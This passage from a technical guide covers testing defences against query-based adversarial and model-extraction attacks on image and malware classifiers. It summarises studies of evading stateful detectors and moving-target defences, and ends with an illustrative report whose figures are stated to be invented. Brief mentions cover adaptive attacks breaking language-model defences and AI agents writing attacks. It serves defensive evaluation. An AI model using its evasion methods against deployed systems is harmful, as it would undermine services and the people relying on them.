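Another approach is meant to distinguish attacks from harmless sequences of similar images, such as frames from a security camera. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes a detector that groups similar queries and then tests whether their scores are correlated over time. Unlike a camera, an attacker chooses each query based on earlier scores. The detector flagged none of 100 sequences of camera frames on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, while Blacklight flagged all 100 on CIFAR-10 and 96 on ImageNet. The new detector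 recognised attacks after an average of 20 to 45 queries and used at most about 25 MB of memory.

The paper reports a false-alarm rate of 6% on a mixed stream of ImageNet queries. It defines that rate in two incompatible ways, so 6% could be the share of honest queries that were flagged or the share of alarms that were false. The tests did not include SPSA or NES. The probes within one SPSA step don't depend on each other's answers, so the correlation over time may be harder to find.

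### How far adapted attacks reduced detection

*Blacklight* tests its defense against attackers who know how it works. The strongest attack succeeded on up to 25% of images when the secret offset was switched off. With the offset on, the paper reports a 0% success rate, even for an attacker who knew the other settings. An attacker who waited for the daily reset after each rejection would have needed about three years to attack one image.

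Later attacks did much better. Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS) uses rejections to learn which queries a detector accepts. Li and colleagues applied it to six attacks on up to four datasets, with rejection switched on. The table also includes PIHA, a detector that uses perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when an image changes slightly.

| Detector | Attack queries flagged, plain attacks | Queries before first detection | False alarms on video frames | Success of OARS attacks |
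|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 71% | 5 | 31.68% | 77.63% |
| PIHA | 77% | 5 | 23.66% | 87.72% |
| Query provenance analysis | 96% | 20 | 0.23% | 4.08% |

The adapted NES attack succeeded against Blacklight on 99% of CIFAR-10 images and all ImageNet images. It succeeded on no images in either dataset against query provenance analysis. The highest success rate against that detector was 20%, for an adapted Square Attack on CIFAR-10. Some of those successful attacks took fewer than ten queries, and the detector evaluates only trees with more than 15.

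These results are encouraging, but Li and colleagues trained the tree classifier on examples of the same six attacks they used to test it. How well it recognises an unfamiliar attack is still uncertain.

The camera-frame detector's resistance to OARS is harder to judge. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* reports that two OARS attacks never succeeded against its similarity check within 50,000 queries. But the paper also reports no successes for them against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Li and colleagues measured success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two attacks, so the adapted attacks in the newer test were probably weak.

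Newer attacks may evade a detector without an added step to disguise their queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight detected competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time but never detected the paper's own attack.

A defender can respond by making the detector more sensitive, but it will then also flag more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on detection and relates them to the rate of false alarms. Blacklight showed the same trade-off when it was retuned in the camera-frame study. It no longer flagged any camera sequences, but it caught only 53% of attack sequences on CIFAR-10 and 41% on ImageNet.

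### Defences against extraction

Defences against extraction look for other signs or make the answers less useful. The table compares them for a Copycat attacker who uses hard labels and natural photographs.

| Defence | Effect on this attacker | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA, a test on the distribution of queries | Little, because the queries look natural | False alarms for unusual collections of images |
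| Out-of-distribution detection | Can block unrelated photographs but not relevant ones | Refusals for unusual but genuine images |
| Rounded or perturbed scores | None while the winning class stays the same | Less accurate probabilities |
| Label-only answers | None, because Copycat needs only labels | No probabilities at all |
| Watermarks | Do not prevent copying | Some deliberately wrong answers |

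PRADA measures the distances between an account's queries and raises an alarm if their distribution is not a bell curve. This works best against attackers who generate their own images. In Papernot's method, for example, each new image is the same distance from the one it came from, apart from the effect of clipping, so the distances cluster at one value. Natural photographs don't produce this cluster. Chen and colleagues add that an attacker can hide the pattern among dummy queries. PRADA is also slow on a large service. *Blacklight* measured 3.4 seconds per query with a million queries in one history, and notes that each new query in a history that long barely changes the distribution.

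Out-of-distribution detection is the only defence in the table that directly targets Copycat's usual pool. A face-recognition service can refuse pictures of buses or return useless labels for them. But in the Azure experiment, pictures of faces alone produced an equally accurate copy for less money. The defence is therefore most useful where relevant images are scarce, as they may be in medicine. It also worsens the service for customers with the least typical images, who may need it most.

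Copycat trains on hard labels, so its training set stays the same if the service rounds, perturbs or withholds the scores. To affect Copycat, the service would have to change some of the labels, and honest customers would receive the same errors.

A watermark is a set of deliberately unusual answers that a copy is likely to learn. If a suspected copy repeats them, the owner has evidence of where it came from. If 0.1% of answers were watermarked with a wrong label, a million honest queries would receive 1,000 wrong answers. Watermarking may help an owner whose competitor sells a copied model. It does little against evasion, because an attacker can keep the substitute private and send only the finished adversarial examples.

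Both detector papers propose covering this gap with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made using several other models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it reduced the error rate under transferred FGSM examples from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 7.8% to 14.6%. The FGSM examples came from a network trained on the original data, so the test didn't cover a substitute trained on stolen labels. It also included none of the stronger transfer attacks.

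### What to measure

The number of queries before the first detection is meaningful only relative to the number the attack needs. Detection after twenty queries is early in an SPSA run of thousands, but too late if the attack succeeds on an image after ten. A tester should report the spread across images as well as the average, and count only queries that the service answered.

An alarm doesn't stop an attack by itself. In the first table, NES set off 6,377 alarms and still succeeded every time. The main result should therefore be the attack's success rate with rejection switched on, at the same ε and query budget used without the detector.

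The attack code should also discard any pair in which the service rejects a query, because SPSA needs both answers. If the service rejects 98.3% of queries at random, it answers both queries in only about 1 pair in 3,500, which leaves two or three usable pairs from a step with 8,192 directions. Code that scores each rejection as zero would add false differences to the gradient estimate, and the attack could fail for that reason alone. The tester should report how many pairs remained.

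A service needs to measure a detector's false alarm rate on its own traffic. *Blacklight* reports a rate of 1.74% for its detector, while Li and colleagues measured 31.68% for the same detector on frames from the same collection of YouTube videos. The *Blacklight* test removed 33,227 identical frames out of 587,137, but counting all of those as false alarms would raise its rate only to about 7%, which leaves the rest of the gap unexplained.

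Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, of which 100 belong to an attack. A detector that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about 1,100 alarms, and ten out of eleven will be false. Rejecting one query harms a customer less than closing their account, which is one reason Blacklight rejects queries but doesn't close accounts.

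The tester should repeat the attack with its queries spread over many accounts and mixed with legitimate traffic, and continue the test past at least one history reset. Li and colleagues ran four attacks at once, with attack queries making up 1% of the traffic. Their detector still found 94% of the attack queries when the attacks targeted different images, and 97% when they targeted the same one.

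For Copycat, the equivalent test sends the whole pool through the detector. The tester records how many labels the service returned, trains the substitute on them, and measures the substitute's agreement and transfer. If the service rejected only 0.37% of the pool, the substitute will be almost as good as one trained without the detector, even if the same detector stopped every SPSA run.

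## Testing with an attacker who knows the defence, and reporting the result

Suppose a company wants its image classifier to withstand SPSA and Copycat, each run exactly as published. It makes the service return only labels, so SPSA's gradient estimate is zero. It also makes the service reject photographs that don't resemble the task's images, which rules out most of the images Copycat normally uses as queries. The service now passes both tests, although nearly every adversarial example that fooled the classifier before still does. A tester who knew about the two changes would switch to a label-only attack and collect photographs that resemble the task's images.

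In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) state as an informal theorem that, for any attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They treat attacks designed for earlier defences as a sanity check and want the main evaluation to use an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence under test. Carlini and colleagues add that researchers chose the default settings of existing attacks by trying them on existing defences, so the same settings may work badly on a new one.

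### Thirteen defences attacked again

Tramèr and colleagues re-attacked thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the original papers had included some adaptive attack, compared with only about a third of defence papers in 2018. All thirteen defences were still less robust than their designers had reported, and most added no robustness.

Some of the original attacks had stopped too early. One defence trained several networks to give varied answers, and its designers reported 48% accuracy after ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%, and using 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeated runs and a different attack lowered it to 0%.

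ME-Net, the case closest to an SPSA test, deletes a random selection of an image's pixels, reconstructs the image and then classifies it. Its designers reported that it withstood SPSA and the label-only Boundary Attack, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that both attacks do poorly against randomised defences. SPSA can average out the randomness, but it may need many more queries than it would against a fixed model.

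The re-attack used gradients, with an approximation for the reconstruction step. A first version followed the gradient for one random deletion at a time and reduced ME-Net's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 35% at ε = 8/255. Averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step lowered this to 15%. The accuracy of ME-Net combined with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%. The same network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%, so adding ME-Net made the network less robust, which only a comparison with that baseline could show.

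Another of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, shows how a transfer test can mislead. It keeps only the largest values in each layer, so tiny changes to the image make the score jump. Its designers argued that adversarial examples made on an independently trained copy were the strongest attack available without the model's gradients. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of each image. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary version and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. In their experience, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

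All thirteen defences were claimed to withstand attackers with full access, and most of the successful re-attacks used that access. These re-attacks prove that the adversarial examples exist, but an attacker who can only query the classifier might need a very large number of queries to find them.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues count more than thirty published defences that failed under later analysis. They add that searching without gradients is often enough to break a defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that defences are still being proposed and then broken. Adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it doesn't protect against kinds of change that were absent from training.

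Researchers have found the same weakness in tests of other defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences for language models. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing training images. Fixed attacks with fixed settings had made those defences look more effective than they were, and simple adaptations recovered substantially more than the fixed attacks did.

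Standard attack suites are still popular. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) measures robustness with AutoAttack, which combines three gradient attacks with Square Attack. Its fixed settings make models easy to compare. But AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defences that custom attacks broke completely, out of the four that both its designers and Tramèr and colleagues tested.

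Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. AI agents have since weakened that conclusion, because an agent can read a defence's paper and code and write an attack for it. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that a group of agents broke 87% of textbook-style defences and 37% of those with real research code. The agents used 2025 models, and newer ones probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attacks on language models that beat more than 30 published methods. A tester can now try many custom attacks with little effort, but an agent's failure to break a defence is still weak evidence that the defence is robust.

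An attacker adapting to a service that monitors its queries also adjusts the attack while it runs. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its actions, to choose an attack's step sizes and how to disguise its queries, based on the service's responses. Unlike OARS, these attacks evaded Blacklight without information about which queries it rejected, so hiding rejections from the attacker isn't a sufficient defence.

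### Moving target defences for malware detection

Rashid and Such were the first to compare several moving target defences under attack. The detector had to tell malicious programs from harmless ones, and the attacker had to change a malicious program so that the detector passed it. Rashid and Such tested four moving target defences: DeepMTD, Morphence, MTDeep and their own StratDef. For comparison, they included two voting systems and an adversarially trained network.

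Two of the datasets, DREBIN and AndroZoo, contain Android apps, and SLEIPNIR contains Windows programs. Each program is represented as a list of zeros and ones that records which features it has, such as a permission or a call to a system function. The attacker could add some features to the Android apps and remove others, but could only add features to the Windows programs.

One attacker saw only the detector's labels, while the other also had its training data. Neither knew that the detector was a moving target defence, although the new attacks allowed for that possibility. The study therefore gives its attackers less knowledge than Carlini and colleagues recommend, and a fully informed attacker might do better.

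The new transfer attack works in four steps.

1. Label a set of programs by querying the detector.
2. Train four different substitutes on the labels: a decision tree, a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine.
3. Make an adversarial example on one substitute and undo any change that the rules don't permit.
4. Submit the example only if it fools at least three of the four substitutes.

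The attacker who sees only labels reached a peak evasion rate of about 96% on both Android datasets and 42% on Windows. According to the abstract, the new strategies can raise evasion by more than 50%, but the list of contributions gives the increase as "up to 50%". Against most defences on Android, evasion rose less, from about 50% with earlier strategies to 65% or more.

Part of the gain comes from how Rashid and Such calculate the rate. They divide the number of examples that fool the detector by the number that fool the substitutes, so examples that fail the local check don't count as failures. Suppose 160 examples fool one substitute and 80 of them evade the detector, a rate of 50%. If only 90 pass the stricter check and 63 of those evade the detector, the rate rises to 70% even though fewer examples evade it. The check does save the attacker from submitting examples that are likely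 to fail, which matters when failures attract attention.

On Android, substitutes trained on 100 samples or fewer often achieved high evasion rates, and even two samples gave an evasion rate of around 40%. A substitute can't learn much about a particular detector from two labels, so a good deal of the success must come from weaknesses that malware detectors share.

The study also included direct attacks, which copied features from harmless programs into malicious ones until the detector labelled them harmless. These attacks used only the detector's labels and at most 500 queries per program, and their average evasion rate was 72% on DREBIN, 69% on SLEIPNIR and 90% on AndroZoo. The direct attack also evaded Morphence on Windows, where Morphence had let through only about 1% of the transferred examples.

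Rashid and Such sent each successful example 100 times and counted how often it worked. The rate was 100% for every defence except StratDef, where it averaged between 53% and 95% depending on the dataset. This is weak evidence about renewal in Morphence, because 100 repeats usually fit within one pool's limit of 1,000 queries. MTDeep and DeepMTD barely changed models, because MTDeep's selection method had settled on a single model and DeepMTD builds new ones only when the system is idle.

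An attacker can also discover when Morphence renews its models. Rashid and Such sent one program 10,000 times and saw the answer switch at around 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 8,000 queries, all multiples of the query limit that triggers a renewal. An attacker who knows this limit can plan to finish between two renewals, unless other customers' queries use up the limit first.

They draw five recommendations for defenders:

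- Check that the deployed defence really changes its answers.
- Combine different kinds of model, and not only neural networks.
- Don't let user queries alone decide when the models change.
- Assume that attackers will learn the settings.
- Add a detector that can recognise an attack in progress.

A timer stops the attacker from controlling when changes happen, but a fast attacker can then send more queries between them. At 1,800 requests a minute, an attacker can send 108,000 between hourly changes. A defender could combine a timer with a query limit.

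### What carries over to images

The methods apply to image classifiers better than the numerical results do. Someone testing an image classifier can train several kinds of substitute, check examples locally, and send the same image many times to see whether the service's output changes. The recommendations also don't depend on binary features.

One hundred labels may not be enough to test an image classifier, because the query counts from the malware attacks depend on the kind of input. Changing a malware feature from 0 to 1 is a large step, and the attacker could change as many permitted features as necessary, with no equivalent of ε. An image attacker has to combine thousands of small changes. The kinds of changes permitted also matter. When attackers could only add features on Windows, average evasion by transfer was 12.9%, compared with 50% to 56% on Android.

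Rashid and Such also worked only with the lists of features. They checked each change against rules meant to keep the program working, but they didn't rebuild and run the altered programs.

### A fair test of a changing service

An attack on a service with several models should look for an image that fools as many of them as possible. Suppose model k answers with probability w_k. The success rate of a changed image x′ with correct class y is

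s(x′) = Σ_k w_k · [f_k(x′) ≠ y]

where the bracket is 1 if model k gets the image wrong and 0 if it doesn't. This rate is flat almost everywhere, so SPSA has to follow the average margin instead. The two can disagree. If three models are equally likely to answer and their margins are −9, 2 and 2, the average is about −1.7, which looks like a success although only one model is wrong. Counting any margin below −1 as −1 prevents this, because the attack then gains nothing by pushing further on a model that it has already fooled. The tester should choose the final image by its measured success rate.

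An attack on a randomised defence has to average over the randomness at every step. Another of the thirteen defences, Mixup Inference, blends each image with random others. Its designers had averaged only the finished results of several weak attacks, and accuracy stayed at about 57%. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged over the random blends at every step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence. Carlini and colleagues also advise testing the attack with the randomness fixed first, because an attack that fails even on one unchanging model is itself faulty.

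Every query should count towards renewal, including probes, repeats, queries that label data for the substitute, and simulated customer traffic. If each pool serves 1,000 queries, an SPSA step with 8,192 directions would then use up 16 pools. A tester who can build only 20 pools can keep a few unseen for the final measurement and reuse the rest in random order, though this reuse somewhat favours the attacker. If the attack faced a fixed pool, the report should say so.

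The tester should submit each finished adversarial example immediately, again after one renewal of the pool, and again after several. They should also recheck the original images each time, because a new pool may misclassify some of them. Otherwise, mistakes caused by a drop in ordinary accuracy will look like adversarial examples that survived.

For extraction, it helps to compare a substitute trained before renewal with one retrained afterwards on the same number of labels. If the old substitute works as well as the new one, renewal hasn't hindered the copying. If only the new one works, the labels used to retrain it belong in the attacker's query count.

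When answers vary, the number of attempts matters too. An image that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt succeeds at least once in r attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^r

Tramèr and colleagues found a defence that misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time. At 10%, ten attempts produce at least one error 65% of the time, even without an attack. The tester should therefore send the unaltered images as often as the adversarial examples and report both error rates.

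### The worst result for each image

Suppose a classifier gets ten images right before any attack. SPSA then fools it on images 1 to 4, and Copycat fools it on images 5 to 8. Its accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, but it gets only images 9 and 10 right under both, so its accuracy is 20% against an attacker who can use either method.

Carlini and colleagues recommend this calculation for every evaluation. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. The figure to report is

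mean over x of [minimum over a of c(a, x)]

which is 0.2 here. Averaging first and then taking the lower of the two averages gives 0.6. More generally, if the attacks leave accuracies A and B, and ordinary accuracy is C, the combined figure lies between A + B − C (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of A and B. Images that the model got wrong from the start count as wrong throughout.

A real attacker can achieve the combined result by trying one method, checking the answer, and using the other where the first failed. This requires the sum of both query budgets. If the service gives random answers, the tester should query the chosen images again, because picking the worse of two noisy results exaggerates the attack's success.

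### A report with invented numbers

All the figures below are invented. The test uses 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, untargeted attacks and a maximum change of 8/255. The service returns probabilities to four decimals and renews its models after a fixed number of queries. The tester knows how the defence works and has adapted both attacks to it. Percentages are remaining accuracy unless the row is labelled otherwise.

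| Measure | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Defended service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| SPSA, 2,000 queries per image | 6% | 63% | 78% |
| SPSA, 20,000 queries per image | 0% | 57% | 66% |
| SPSA, 200,000 queries per image | 0% | 54% | 60% |
| Agreement of the substitute with the target | 93% | 88% | 91% |
| Copycat, 100,000 labels in total | 22% | 70% | 60% |
| Transfer, as a share of images first classified correctly | 77% | 17% | 34% |
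| SPSA images, one renewal later | no renewal | no renewal | 74% |
| Copycat images, one renewal later | no renewal | no renewal | 63% |
| Worst result per image, before renewal | 0% | 52% (49–55%) | 45% (42–48%) |

The undefended column shows that SPSA works at this budget. On the defended service, accuracy was still falling at 200,000 queries, so 60% is an upper limit. Reporting SPSA alone would have wrongly ranked the service 6 points above the adversarially trained model, when it is 7 points worse once the report combines the attacks image by image.

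Renewal undid nearly half of SPSA's successes but few of Copycat's. Before renewal, each attack lowered accuracy by 31 points. Afterwards, the SPSA images still lowered it by 17 points and the Copycat images by 28, assuming the new models also classify 91% of the original images correctly.

The ranges in the last row cover the uncertainty from testing only 1,000 images. Random seeds, the starting numbers for a program's random choices, add a separate uncertainty. Suppose the longest SPSA run, repeated with five seeds, leaves the defended service with accuracies of 58.9%, 60.4%, 59.6%, 61.2% and 59.9%. The mean is 60.0%, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 points either way. That interval covers only the variation between seeds on these particular images. A different set of 1,000 images could easily shift the result by 3 points.

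The tester should also vary the random seed used to train the substitute and, where practical, the defence. Keeping the worst result per image across five seeds gives the attacker five attempts, so the tester has to multiply the query budget by five.

The settings, code and trained models should accompany the table so that others can repeat the test. The adapted attacks that failed should be included too. Tramèr and colleagues complain that earlier papers usually showed only the final, successful attack, without explaining how the researchers found it or what else they tried.
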